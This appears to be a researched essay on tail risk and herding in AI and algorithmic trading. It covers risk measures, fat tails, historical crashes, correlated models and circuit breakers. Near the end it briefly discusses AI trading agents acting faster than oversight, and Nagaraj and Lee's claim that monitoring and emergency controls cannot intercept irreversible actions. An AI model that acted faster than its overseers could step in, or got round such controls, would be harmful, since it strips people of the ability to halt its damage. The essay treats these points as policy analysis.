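[(0.001 × 2,000) − (0.009 × 1)] / 0.01 = 199.1

or about $199 million. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, warn against a common shortcut, which is to average every outcome at least as bad as the value at risk. In this example every day is at least that bad, so the shortcut gives a loss of only $1 million.

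Value at risk can also behave oddly when a firm combines its parts. Suppose a bank has ten desks running the invented strategy, and their losses are independent. The chance that at least one desk suffers the loss on a given day is just under 1%, so the bank's 99% value at risk is still a profit, of $10 million. With an eleventh desk, the chance rises to 1.09% and the value at risk jumps to a loss of $1.99 billion. Acerbi and Tasche think this kind of behaviour disqualifies a risk measure. A regulator who has checked that each branch of a bank holds enough capital should be able to trust that the whole bank does.

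Expected shortfall avoids both faults, but the figure of $199 million came from knowing the odds. A firm that doesn't know them has to estimate the measure from its records, by averaging the worst ten days out of 1,000. What it finds depends on luck:

| Losses in 1,000 recorded days | Probability | Average day | 99% value at risk | 99% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | $1 million profit | No loss | No loss |
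| One | 37% | $1 million loss | No loss | $199 million |
| Two | 18% | $3 million loss | No loss | $399 million |
| Three or more | 8% | $5 million loss or worse | Almost always no loss | $599 million or more |

Replacing value at risk with expected shortfall therefore helps a firm only if its records contain the disaster, and 37% of firms have records that don't.

### Why large price moves are so common

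The invented strategy has only two outcomes, but a market can move by any amount, so the danger depends on how quickly moves become rarer as they get larger. Under a normal distribution (the bell curve), a fall of ten standard deviations, the usual measure of spread, is nearly 40 million billion times rarer than a fall of five.

Price changes have fat tails, which means that extreme moves are much more common than a bell curve implies. The tails roughly follow a power law, in which the chance that a price change r is larger than some size x shrinks as

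P(|r| > x) ∝ x^(−α)

Gopikrishnan and Meyer's *Inverse Cubic Law for the Distribution of Stock Price Variations* (1998) analysed every trade in every share on the three major American stock markets in 1994 and 1995, and found that the tail exponent α was about 3. With an α of 3, a move twice as large is only 2³ = 8 times rarer. For daily returns, *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance* (2024) puts α between 3 and 5 for almost everything people trade, including cryptocurrencies.

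One reason for the fat tails is that turbulent days come in clusters. Suppose that price changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1% on calm days and 5% on the one day in twenty that is turbulent. A fall of more than 10% then happens about once in 880 days. Under a single bell curve with the same overall spread, it would happen less than once in 100 billion days. A developer who fits that single curve to the data underestimates the chance of such a fall by a factor of more than 100 million, even though the curve describes typical days roughly correctly.

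Researchers disagree about what causes the turbulence. *Towards Realistic and Interpretable Market Simulations* (2025) describes one theory that a few very large investors place very large orders, and another that investors copy one another. According to the self-organized criticality review, the first is doubtful because large price moves seem to follow sudden shortages of liquidity more than unusually large orders.

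Bouchaud, a physicist at the investment firm CFM, adds in *Mandelbrot, Financial Markets and the Origins of "Econophysics"* (2026) that many big market moves cannot be traced to public news. He attributes them to the internal state of the market, such as how much traders have borrowed and how similar their positions are. If he is right, a trading program can face an extreme move without any outside event to warn its operators.

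### How past profit selects for hidden losses

A firm can choose a dangerous strategy without intending to. Suppose it tests 100 candidates on one year of data (250 trading days). Fifty are versions of the invented strategy, and their losses occur independently. The other fifty are sound. They earn an average of $0.5 million a day, with a standard deviation of $5 million and no hidden risk of a disastrous loss. By the end of the year, about 39 of the dangerous strategies have made exactly $250 million each. The sound ones have made $125 million on average, and only about three of them have made more than $250 million. If the firm keeps the ten most profitable candidates, about seven will be dangerous strategies that lose money in the long run.

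Adjusting for risk in the usual way makes this worse. The Sharpe ratio divides a strategy's average return by its volatility, or how much its returns vary. The 39 lucky strategies' returns have not varied at all, so their Sharpe ratios are infinite and they take all ten places. Ranking by Sharpe ratio can also place excellent results too low. *Great year, bad Sharpe?* (2023) shows that when returns have fat tails, the strategies with the highest ratios never have the best long-term performance.

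Training can have the same effect inside a single program. A reinforcement learning program of the kind described earlier estimates the reward that follows each action. If the $2 billion loss never occurs during training, the estimate for a day's trading settles at $1 million, against zero for staying out, so the program trades. If the loss occurs once in 500 training days, the estimate drops to about −$3 million and the program stays out. So training doesn't always favour taking the hidden risk. But a developer who trains several versions and keeps whichever earns most on recent, calm data will discard the cautious ones.

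Real markets provide good evidence of this pattern. *Risk Premia* (Lempérière, Deremble and colleagues, 2014) compared well-known strategies in shares, bonds, currencies, options and credit. Strategies with higher Sharpe ratios tended to have more negative skewness, which means their largest moves were more often losses. For American shares since 1928, the largest 5% of daily moves wiped out half of what the other 95% had earned.

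However, the same research found a clear exception in trend following, the practice of buying what has recently risen and selling what has fallen. It made money and its largest moves tended to be gains, so a good record does not prove that a strategy carries a hidden risk of disaster. Lempérière and colleagues also suggest that much of the extra return investors receive is payment for accepting tail risk. Unlike the invented strategy, one that earns this payment can be worth running if the payment is large enough and the firm can survive the loss.

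People can exploit the same weakness deliberately. *The Hedge Fund Game* shows how a fund manager with no skill can use options to match a skilled manager's returns exactly with high probability, at a small risk of ruin. Makarov and Plantin (2015), in *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*, calculate that managers who want to look more skilled than they are do best by taking on hidden tail risk. According to Foster and Young (2010), in *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers*, delaying bonuses or reclaiming them after a loss doesn't fully solve the problem. A computer search that ranks strategies by past profit can pick the same trades without any motive to deceive.

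### Three reasons a loss can be missing from the data

The simplest reason is that the data contain few rare events. Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, puts financial crises at about one year in 43 in *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a set of lecture slides. At that rate, twenty years of data have a 62% chance of containing no crisis. Recording every trade instead of every closing price would multiply the data thousands of times without adding any crises. A longer history or records from more countries would help.

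Conditions can also change after training. Magnuson (2020), in *Artificial Financial Intelligence*, imagines a program trained on American share prices from 1995 to 2000, during the dotcom boom. It would have learned that technology start-ups outperform everything else, and might have recommended Pets.com, which raised $82 million from investors in 2000 and went bankrupt nine months later. The program would have had plenty of examples, but they came from market conditions that no longer held.

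If the invented strategy's $2 billion loss came only once in 100,000 days, the strategy would earn $0.98 million a day on average, and a firm would be right to use it. It would lose money on average if the loss came more often than once in 2,001 days. A new regulation or a crowd of imitators could make the loss that common, and the record would still show a $1 million profit every day until the loss occurred. More data from before the change would make things worse, because it would increase confidence in an estimate that is no longer true.

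Other losses have no precedent. The example lists two outcomes, but an exchange could also close for a month, leaving the firm unable to sell. Neither value at risk nor expected shortfall includes an outcome that nobody has listed, and no amount of data or retraining will supply its probability.

### Danielsson on risk and uncertainty

Danielsson also uses these unprecedented losses to argue more broadly against relying on AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Stability of Markets* (Danielsson, 2017) starts from the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, which people can measure because they have enough experience to estimate the probabilities, and uncertainty, which they know matters but cannot quantify. Danielsson argues that AI manages risk very well but copes badly with uncertainty, since no one can train a program on data that do not exist.

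The main example is the 2008 crisis. Danielsson writes that if the stock market fell by $200 billion today, hardly anything would happen, because this is a known risk. Yet potential losses of less than $200 billion on subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak credit, nearly brought down the financial system. Banks had packaged these loans into CDOs, securities that pool many debts and divide the repayments among investors, and had attached guarantees to supply cash if funding dried up. Nobody had seen how that combination behaved in a housing slump, so a program would have had no examples to learn from.

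Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, argue that every crisis has the same underlying causes (too much debt, a rush for safe assets and a lack of information about who owes what), but the details differ each time. How a crisis unfolds also depends on how governments and banks react under stress, which they often don't know in advance. Firms learn to trust AI on simple, repetitive tasks and gradually hand it more important ones. The result is "wrong-way risk", in which AI is least reliable when the decisions matter most. Danielsson makes the same point in *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability* (2025).

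This argument is strong for price predictors, which can use only the patterns in their data, but less convincing for AI in general. According to the 2017 column, AI cannot reason about outcomes it has not seen, but general-purpose language models can now work through hypothetical crises in some detail. They still have no data to calculate how likely such a crisis is. And if debt, panic and poor information lie behind every crisis, a program that tracks these conditions could give a useful warning without predicting exactly what will go wrong. Danielsson and Uthemann themselves cite studies in which machine learning helped to identify crises, though they doubt it would help with unprecedented ones.

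Using a theoretical model, they predict that AI will reduce everyday volatility but make extreme events worse. They have not measured this effect in markets.

### Black swans and magnified errors

In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, the legal scholar Kolt (2024) borrows the term "black swan" from Nassim Taleb, who applied it to financial crises. A black swan is an event that lies outside normal expectations, has an extreme impact, and seems explicable once it has happened. Kolt's algorithmic black swans are large-scale harms to society from the widespread use of unsafe AI. They come from complicated interactions between technology and institutions, and no single program causes them.

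Kolt argues that such harms get so little attention because people, including lawmakers, tend to overlook rare disasters, and because conventional risk analysis encourages them to dismiss anything that seems improbable or is hard to quantify. This supports part of premise 3, but it is a claim about human psychology and policymaking rather than about what trading firms do. The article mentions trading algorithms only briefly, as a technology that has already caused financial turmoil. The $2 billion loss isn't a black swan for anyone who knows its probability, though it would feel like one to a firm that had seen only the profits.

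Magnuson thinks the main danger of AI in finance is its capacity to magnify human error, and is sceptical of warnings about machines that surpass human intelligence. Badly chosen or wrongly entered data can cause mistakes throughout a system that relies on them. Magnuson cites a report by the consultancy McKinsey that an Asia-Pacific bank lost $4 billion by applying interest-rate models to incorrectly entered data. People may also give a program's output too much weight because they have no way to refute it. Small errors can spread from firm to firm as their programs react to one another.

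One objection is that all this is equally true of human traders, who are biased, learn from limited experience and follow fashions. Magnuson calls this the "mirror critique". He agrees that the flaws of AI are related to those of people, but replies that similar-sounding failures can differ in important ways. For tail risk, the most important difference is probably scale, because a firm can run the same mistaken model in many markets at once and so do more damage than a single trader who misunderstands one market.

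### Stress tests, simulations and limits

A firm can look beyond past data by running a stress test, in which somebody chooses a bad event and works out how much the firm would lose, without estimating how likely the event is. For the invented strategy, asking how much it could lose on the worst possible day would reveal the $2 billion loss before trading began. Magnuson wants regulators to have the power to test AI systems in this way, by feeding them artificial inputs and analysing the outputs.

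Engineers can find out how a fixed program would react in a hypothetical case by running it through the case and observing which orders it places. Danielsson argues that employers cannot ask AI to explain how it would react, as they can with a job candidate, because its decisions are so hard to explain. But the observed orders are better evidence than a candidate's promise. This test works less well for language-model agents, which may act differently the next time.

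The main weakness of stress tests is that somebody has to think of the event. A test in 2006 would have revealed the subprime problem only if it had combined falling house prices, the CDOs and the banks' guarantees. Danielsson also advises caution about having AI write the scenarios, because it may produce implausible ones.

Another option is to train programs on crises, real or simulated. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for an Options Market Maker*. An options market maker accumulates positions that gain or lose value as share prices move. The standard protection is delta hedging, holding just enough shares to cancel the effect of a small price move. The researchers let a reinforcement learning program choose a larger or smaller hedge each day, and trained it to improve its expected shortfall, here its average result in the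 worst 5% of cases. They tested it on the American market from January 2018 to August 2023, a period that includes the COVID-19 crash.

They trained copies of the program on five kinds of data:

| Training data | Tail loss compared with delta hedging |
|---|---|
| Simulated prices with constant volatility | 1.0% larger |
| The same simulator, given the volatility of the test period | The same |
| Simulated prices with changing volatility | 1.1% smaller |
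| Real share prices from 1996–2017, with option values from a formula | 1.9% smaller |
| Real share and option prices from 1996–2017 | 3.3% smaller |

The simplest simulator could not produce a crash, and training on it did not help. Training on the richer simulator produced only a third of the improvement that came from real history. A program can learn from simulated crises only about the kinds of trouble that the simulator's designers included.

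Over all five training runs, the program trained on real data reduced the tail loss by 3.1%. It reduced the loss by 8.9% in volatile, falling markets but increased it by 7% to 10% in rising ones. The program had learned to keep a small bet on falling prices, especially after a fall had begun. That paid off in 2020 and 2022, but it would be costly when prices recovered quickly.

The gain is also uncertain, because every test used the same stretch of history. When Chen and colleagues allowed for this by resampling the history in blocks of about three months, they could not distinguish the improvement from zero. Programs trained to limit more extreme losses, by reducing their 99% value at risk, cut that measure by only 0.4% on average, and at least one of three runs made it worse. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of training data changes how a program handles a crash, but only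 weak evidence that training can make a program safe in one.

Simple rules did fairly well by comparison. The best of the six that the researchers tried kept the hedge close to 95% of the standard amount. It achieved about half of the program's overall improvement and cost very little in calm, rising markets. But the researchers had chosen the rules' settings from the same historical data, so these rules also depended on the past.

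A position limit can protect a firm that doesn't know how likely a large loss is. If the firm decides that it must never lose more than $50 million in a day, it can run the invented strategy at one-fortieth of its original size. The strategy is still a bad bet, but the firm survives the loss. The limit has to apply to how much the position could lose. A limit on value at risk would be useless, because that measure shows a profit for this strategy at any size.

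The drawback of a limit is that the firm sees the lost profit every day and almost never sees the benefit. Trading at one-fortieth of the size cuts the daily profit from $1 million to $25,000, and after four good years a manager will find it hard to explain why the firm gave up nearly $1 billion.

That temptation would remain without the program, because human risk managers overlook tail risk too. Danielsson admits this but thinks they are less likely to, since they can draw on theory and broader experience. The subprime example counts against that claim, because people ran the banks that failed to see the danger in 2008. The more realistic choice is between combinations of people and programs, and a limit that neither can raise after a run of good days protects against the errors of both. But it protects only one firm at a time, and many firms can still all try to sell at once while each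 is within its limit.

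## How separate trading programs fail together

A limit on losses can make a program sell. Suppose a fund tells its program to sell some of its shares whenever their price falls, so that the fund never loses more than it can afford. Each sale lowers the price slightly, and if other funds that own the shares have programs with similar rules, those programs sell too. The price falls again, which makes the first program sell more.

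How far this goes depends on a number r, the further fall in percentage points that automatic sales cause after each fall of 1%. If bad news lowers the price by s, the first round of sales lowers it by another r × s, the second by r² × s, and so on:

total fall = s + rs + r²s + r³s + … = s / (1 − r)

A shock of 2% then has these results:

| r | Fall after one round of sales | After five rounds | In the end |
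|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 0.6 | 3.2% | 4.8% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 3.8% | 9.4% | 20% |
| 1 | 4% | 12% | No limit |

Above 1, each round of sales is larger than the one before. A real price can't fall by more than 100%, so the loop eventually stops because the programs run out of shares to sell, other investors decide the shares are cheap, or the exchange halts trading.

The value of r depends on how much the programs sell after each 1% fall and how far those sales move the price. If they sell €300 million for each 1% fall, and every €100 million sold lowers the price by 0.2%, r is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. If market makers then get nervous and cut back their offers to buy, so that every €100 million sold lowers the price by 0.3%, r rises to 0.9, and the 2% shock ends in a fall of 20% instead of 5%. A rule that has been harmless for years can therefore become dangerous within an afternoon, even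 if the programs have not changed.

Investors who buy when prices fall have the opposite effect. If they buy €100 million for each 1% fall, net sales drop to €200 million, and r drops to 0.4 in the calm market and 0.6 in the nervous one.

The formula is only a rough guide, because it assumes that r stays constant and that doubling sales doubles the price change. In many markets the price change is roughly proportional to the square root of the amount sold, so selling four times as much only doubles it. Very large loops therefore tend to slow down.

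### Portfolio insurance in 1987

The crash of 19 October 1987 is the classic example of such a loop. In the years before it, pension funds and other institutions had bought "portfolio insurance", a formula for selling shares as prices fell. They managed $60 billion to $90 billion of shares this way, according to *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026).

One common version works as follows. A fund worth €100 million decides that it must never be worth less than €80 million. The difference of €20 million is its cushion, and the formula keeps three times the cushion, €60 million, in shares and the rest in cash. If shares fall by 10%, the fund loses €6 million and its cushion shrinks to €14 million. The formula now allows only €42 million in shares, but the fund still has €54 million, so it sells €12 million worth. In general, with a multiple m and shares worth e,

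sales = (m − 1) × e × the fall in price

which here is 2 × €60 million × 10%. A higher multiple means larger sales and a higher r.

The formula protects a single fund quite well as long as someone will buy the shares it sells, but in October 1987 many funds needed buyers at the same time.

Danielsson and Uthemann oversimplify when they say the crash "was due to algorithmic trading". Share prices also fell steeply in countries where hardly anyone used portfolio insurance, and the insured shares were only 2% or 3% of the American market by value. The economists Gerard Gennotte and Hayne Leland (who had helped to invent portfolio insurance) suggested how such a small part of the market could matter so much. Other investors could not tell that a formula was behind the sales, so they might have thought the sellers had bad news and refused to buy shares they would otherwise have considered a bargain.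 In terms of the multiplier, this mistaken suspicion would have made each sale move the price further.

### The quantitative funds in August 2007

A loop can also do serious damage without moving the market as a whole. In the second week of August 2007, several hedge funds that used statistical models to choose shares suddenly lost large amounts, while the main American share indexes barely moved. These funds bought shares that their models rated highly and bet against those rated poorly. Because their models were similar, the funds held many of the same positions.

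Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo of MIT could not see the funds' accounts, so they tested a simple strategy of the same general type on historical prices. It would have lost about 6.9% over three days and then regained 5.9% on the fourth. A fund that had borrowed heavily to enlarge its bets would have lost several times as much. Khandani and Lo concluded that one large fund had probably sold its holdings in a hurry, perhaps to cover losses on mortgages. The sale hurt every fund with similar holdings and forced some of them to sell as well.

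The rebound on the fourth day suggests that nothing was wrong with the companies themselves, but a fund that had sold on the third missed the gains.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the morning of 6 May 2010, American traders were nervous about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the orders waiting to buy the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks 500 large American companies, had shrunk by more than half. At 2:32 a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shares against a fall.

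The fullest account is the official report that the SEC and the CFTC, the American regulators of shares and futures, published that September. The fund company used an execution algorithm that was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. Within the previous twelve months, the company had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts of another large order, using both algorithms and manual trading. This time it sold all 75,000 in about twenty minutes.

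High-frequency firms were among the first buyers. They usually keep their positions small, and they began to sell once they had built up about 3,300 contracts between them. From 2:41 to 2:44, both they and the algorithm were selling, and the price fell by about 3%.

The algorithm's reliance on trading volume now caused trouble, because volume can rise without any new buyers. If 20,000 contracts trade in one minute, a 9% rule means selling 1,800 in the next. If fast traders buy and resell the same few thousand contracts so often that volume reaches 40,000, the rule means selling 3,600. In the fourteen seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the total, but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The regulators called this a "hot potato" effect. By then, outstanding buy orders had shrunk to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's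 level, and the price had fallen by more than 5% in under five minutes.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose, although the algorithm kept selling for several more minutes.

There was also a second crisis, in individual shares. Many firms had set their programs to stop after unusually large price moves, and when the programs all stopped together, few real offers to buy or sell some shares remained. Some trades went through at one cent and others at $100,000. In twenty minutes, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below the shares' prices moments earlier. Most prices were back to normal by about 3 p.m.

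People still disagree about the cause. The regulators began their account with the large sale. The futures exchange replied that the sale was a legitimate hedge, that it made up less than 9% of trading while it was under way, and that more than half of it took place as prices were rising. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) compared trading in the E-mini on 6 May with the three days before. They found that high-frequency traders made the crash more violent but did not start it, and that these traders had followed much the same pattern on the calm days. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) put more weight on a breakdown in the trading between markets that normally keeps the price of the E-mini in line with the shares it tracks.

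In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, which they said had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2017) doubted that his orders had caused the crash, and blamed the nervous market and the speed of the large sale.

All of these accounts can be partly right. The large sale plausibly started the loop, and the disappearance of buyers plausibly kept it going. With so few bids left, each sale moved the price much further than it would have that morning.

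The crash is evidence that different programs can form a loop when the output of one, such as trading volume, is the input of another. Testing the programs one at a time would not have revealed that loop. Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, blame the crash on "homogeneous algorithmic systems" that followed similar strategies. This explanation fits the high-frequency firms fairly well, but not the program that sold the 75,000 contracts, which had a completely different job.

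### Forced sales in October 2025

A larger loop of forced sales occurred in cryptocurrency markets on 10 October 2025. Traders on cryptocurrency exchanges can borrow many times their own money. A trader who puts up €10 to hold €100 of a currency loses the whole stake if the price falls by 10%, so the exchange's program sells the holding before that happens. After Donald Trump threatened new tariffs of 100% on Chinese goods, prices fell, and within a day these programs had closed more than $19 billion of positions, a record. Bitcoin fell by more than 10%, and some smaller currencies lost over half their value within minutes before partly recovering.

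The rules were hardly more advanced than those of 1987, and the fall did not require AI. The exchanges forced sales to protect themselves from customers who could not repay, and each sale made the next more likely. Banks had lent little against the assets, so the losses fell mostly on the traders. That is probably why such a sharp fall did so little damage to the wider economy.

### How shared models and data raise r

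Machine learning can strengthen these loops by making programs more alike. Firms that compete with one another may still buy the same data, copy the same successful designs and retrain their models at about the same times. Meng and Chen describe each AI system's forecast as the true signal plus two errors:

forecast = truth + ρ × shared error + √(1 − ρ²) × own error

Here ρ measures how alike the systems are, and Meng and Chen use a value of 0.6. If both kinds of error have a typical size of 1, the average forecast of N systems has an error with variance

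0.36 + 0.64 / N

This is 0.42 with ten systems and still just above 0.36 with a thousand. The systems' individual errors cancel out as their number grows, but the error they share remains, so the price in a market of thousands of traders can be wrong in the same direction as a single model.

Similar forecasts also lead firms to buy the same shares. When one firm loses money, the others are then more likely to lose money too, and if they have similar limits, they all sell together. This raises r by increasing the sales that follow each fall in price.

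Meng and Chen predict that competition among AI systems will shorten the useful life of a trading signal. In their model, the time a signal takes to lose half its value drops from about five years or more to 18 months. If so, firms may be tempted to borrow more to keep producing the returns their investors expect from smaller advantages. Khandani and Lo suggested that something similar had happened before August 2007. In a simulation that Meng and Chen fitted to patterns in regulatory filings, the portfolios of large investors also became 42% more similar between 2013 and 2024. This is weak evidence about how similar actual portfolios have become.

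Kohli applies the same reasoning to AI advisers for ordinary investors. Each simulated client has an agent, built on one of a few language models, that forecasts returns and proposes how to divide the client's money among 20 American shares and cash. Under an automatic daily risk check, some agents reduce their holdings when prices become more volatile, and some halve them once the client's portfolio has fallen more than 15% from its peak. The underlying share returns are real data from 1990 to 2022, and the agents' trades push prices up or down.

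The first result is about how many independent opinions such a market contains. Kohli's formula, for a very large number of clients, is

independent opinions = 1 / {(1 − h) × [c + (1 − c) × H]}

Kohli sets h, the share of an agent's forecast that comes from the client's own circumstances, at 0.4, and c, the overlap between different companies' models, at 0.48. H, the sum of the squares of the companies' market shares, measures how concentrated the market is. A single provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, which gives an H of 0.66. The bracket is then 0.82 and the answer is about 2.0, meaning that millions of clients would produce as much variety of opinion as two independent investors. Even if countless small providers shared the market, the answer would rise only to 3.5, because their models overlap.

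In Kohli's simulations, shared forecasts mostly led agents to move money from some stocks to others. This caused crowding in particular companies but did not make crashes much worse. Spreading clients among more providers changed the worst market-wide falls by only 0.2%.

The risk checks caused the damage. Kohli compared the AI agents with older automated advisers that used the same forecasts but reviewed each client once every 21 trading days, on staggered dates. The worst five-day market falls added by the agents were 1.47 to 1.90 times as large as those added by the advisers. Doubling the agents' share of the market made these falls about 39% worse. In a replay of 2020, agents with a tenth of the market deepened that year's crash by about 8.6 percentage points. Yet the agents hardly changed the market's ordinary volatility, so years of calm trading would have given little warning.

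Kohli then found that three remedies combined reduced the worst falls by 63%, at no measurable cost to clients: giving the agents different risk settings, spreading their trades over several days, and adding a circuit breaker on their share of trading. Adding random noise to the agents' forecasts made things worse.

These results come from one simulation, and some depend on how Kohli built it. The finding about providers might not hold if the leading models all advised clients to move into cash after the same headline. This could realistically happen, because in research Kohli cites, language models forecasting returns extrapolated recent trends about three times as strongly as human forecasters did. The finding about risk checks is easier to trust because it matches 1987, when the similarity of the funds' formulas mattered more than whether the funds agreed about the economy.

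Nagaraj and Lee, both economists in the Federal Reserve system, prove in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) that a fault in a shared model creates a minimum expected shortfall for the whole group of agents, however many there are. They recommend limiting dependence on any single model before trouble starts. Their numbers are illustrative, and they describe fitting the theory to real markets as an open problem.

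The disagreement is smaller than it looks because the two sides focus on different kinds of failure. Nagaraj and Lee are concerned with a model that is itself faulty, perhaps after a bad update or an attack. Kohli is mostly concerned with models that work normally, but also finds that today's concentration of providers makes the damage from one compromised provider about 5.7 times as large as it would be in a diversified market. More providers would help against a faulty model but would do little if millions of programs followed the same rule for selling.

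### Whether an AI system stays or runs

The programs described so far follow selling rules written in advance. Danielsson and Uthemann consider AI systems that decide for themselves what to do when prices fall. They argue that such a system can either stay, which means keeping its assets or buying more, or run, which means selling whatever it can, calling in loans and refusing new ones. It is right to stay if the trouble passes and to run if it becomes a crisis.

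Suppose that a firm which runs from a false alarm loses €2 million, because it sold cheaply, and that a firm which stays in a real crisis loses €50 million. If p is the probability of a crisis, running is the better choice when

p × 50 > (1 − p) × 2

which is true whenever p is above about 4%. A well-designed system would therefore run from many crises that never happen.

Each firm's choice also affects the others. The first to sell gets the best price and the last may go bankrupt, so a firm that expects others to sell has good reason to sell before them. Suppose ten firms would sell when the probability of a crisis reaches 4%, 6%, 8% and so on up to 22%, and each firm's sales raise that probability by two percentage points. If the probability starts at 3%, no firm sells, but if it starts at 5%, the first firm sells and raises it to 7%, which makes the second sell, and so on until all ten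 have sold. A small difference in the initial news decides whether there is a crisis. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that even the same circumstances can lead to either outcome, depending on what each firm expects the others to do.

By the same reasoning, AI can also calm a market. A system that correctly classifies a shock as minor will buy while prices are low, which reduces r. Together, the two cases lead to Danielsson and Uthemann's prediction that ordinary days will be quieter and extreme ones worse, because AI systems would absorb small shocks well and exit quickly during large ones.

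People also rush to pull their money out, as Silicon Valley Bank's depositors did in 2023, so the important difference with algorithms is speed. Danielsson and Uthemann think a crisis that used to take days or weeks could happen in minutes or hours. Speed is not in the formula for the multiplier, but it affects r. Purchases by outside investors and loans from central banks would both lower r, and a faster crisis leaves less time for investors to find the money and for central banks to arrange the loans.

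This argument is still theoretical. Danielsson and Uthemann wrote in 2024 that AI had not yet caused a notable crisis, and they relied on older trading algorithms for examples. The argument also assumes that an AI system would put its firm's survival first once it detected a serious threat. That is a reasonable guess about a system with such a goal, but a language-model agent may respond unpredictably to an unfamiliar situation.

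### The Bank of England's assessment

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the British financial system as a whole, has become more concerned about these loops. In October 2025 one of its members, Jonathan Hall, told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time, though herding was a possible one (Les Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In November 2026 Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could amplify volatility, threaten liquidity and even collude (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

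The committee published its own assessment on 26 November. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee examined what happens when many AI agents respond to similar information or interact across firms. These agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving firms and regulators less time to respond. The committee noted that this could happen even if every system worked as its owner intended. The programs in the 1987 loop also worked as intended.

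The committee still believes that firms make limited use of such agents in the most important parts of the financial system, and it wants safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority. An October survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority supports the view that use is limited. Among the firms that completed the full survey, 80% used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, 46% had agents that act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% had given agents broad autonomy. The survey covered financial services in general, so these percentages do not measure how much trading the agents do.

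On 16 November, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned about traders who use a small group of AI models trained on overlapping data, and about AI agents that could speed up bank runs, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

The committee is concerned about what happens if the use of AI agents grows, and the survey suggests that it is growing from a low level. None of this is evidence that AI agents have already destabilised a market.

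### What circuit breakers can stop

Regulators' main defence against a loop is to interrupt it. American exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of 1987. These now halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the main index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day.

The 2010 crash did not trigger these breakers, because the market never fell far enough under the rules of the time. The following month, regulators added a breaker for individual shares, which paused trading in a share if its price changed by 10% in five minutes. At first it applied only to companies in the S&P 500 index, and WatersTechnology's *SEC Circuit Breaker Doesn't Go Far Enough* called it a "nice try" that was still outdated. The exchanges later replaced it with price bands, which block trades too far from the recent average price and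 pause trading in the share if its price stays at the edge of the band.

A pause can give other investors time to notice that shares are cheap and place orders, but it does not change anybody's rule for selling. If the price is still low when trading resumes, the fund must still sell €12 million of shares under its portfolio insurance formula. A pause should therefore work best when prices are falling because buyers have briefly disappeared, and worst when the sellers have debts to repay.

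The recovery after the five-second pause in 2010 fits this well, since the large seller was still selling but buyers had returned. But this is only one case, and the price might have turned anyway. The market-wide breakers had their first serious test as the pandemic spread in March 2020. They stopped American trading on four days, and the market did not reach the 13% threshold on any of them. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the pauses had worked as intended, but the exchanges were judging their own rule, and nobody can know how far prices would have fallen without the pauses.

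Circuit breakers can also make a fall worse. If traders expect trading to stop at a certain price, they may hurry to sell before it gets there, which economists call the magnet effect. The best-known example is from China, where in January 2016 the exchanges introduced a 15-minute pause after a fall of 5% and closed for the day after a fall of 7%. On the rule's fourth day, the market reached both thresholds within half an hour of opening, and the authorities suspended the rule that evening. Because the thresholds were so close together, anyone still holding shares after the first pause had a strong reason to sell at once. The American working group found no significant magnet effect in 2020, with thresholds further apart, so the design of the rule seems to matter a good deal.

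Pausing one market can disturb another. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges halted trading in individual shares and funds more than 1,200 times. Traders could not work out what a fund was worth while some of the shares it owned were not trading, and the prices of several large funds fell far below the value of their holdings.

In *Agents of change*, a June 2026 speech for the Bank of England, Sarah Breeden asked whether AI trading needs its own guardrails. These would be similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, but would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. Breeden raised the idea as a question for research and did not propose a rule. She noted that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, though this could change quickly.

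A switch that stopped only AI programs would have to identify them, which is difficult when a firm can combine a learned forecast with hand-written rules. It might also remove the buyers, because many market makers rely on the same kinds of program as the traders who are selling. In 2010, share prices became absurd partly because so many firms had switched their programs off. Dealers also trade large amounts of government bonds and currencies directly with one another, and no single exchange can stop those trades.

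Slowing the programs down may be safer than stopping them. Kohli's most successful remedies did this by spreading sales over time and keeping the agents from all selling at the same threshold. They would also work before a crash began, whereas a circuit breaker acts only after one has started. But a firm that agrees to sell slowly will get a worse price than a rival that doesn't, so firms are unlikely to adopt such rules without pressure from a regulator.

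Nagaraj and Lee argue that monitoring and emergency controls cannot reduce the risk of an irreversible disaster, because they assume the harmful action is complete before anyone can intercept it. That assumption fits a program that sends money to a thief better than it fits a falling share price, which buyers can restore within minutes. Emergency controls therefore seem more useful for trading than their general result suggests, at least until the losses reach people with debts.

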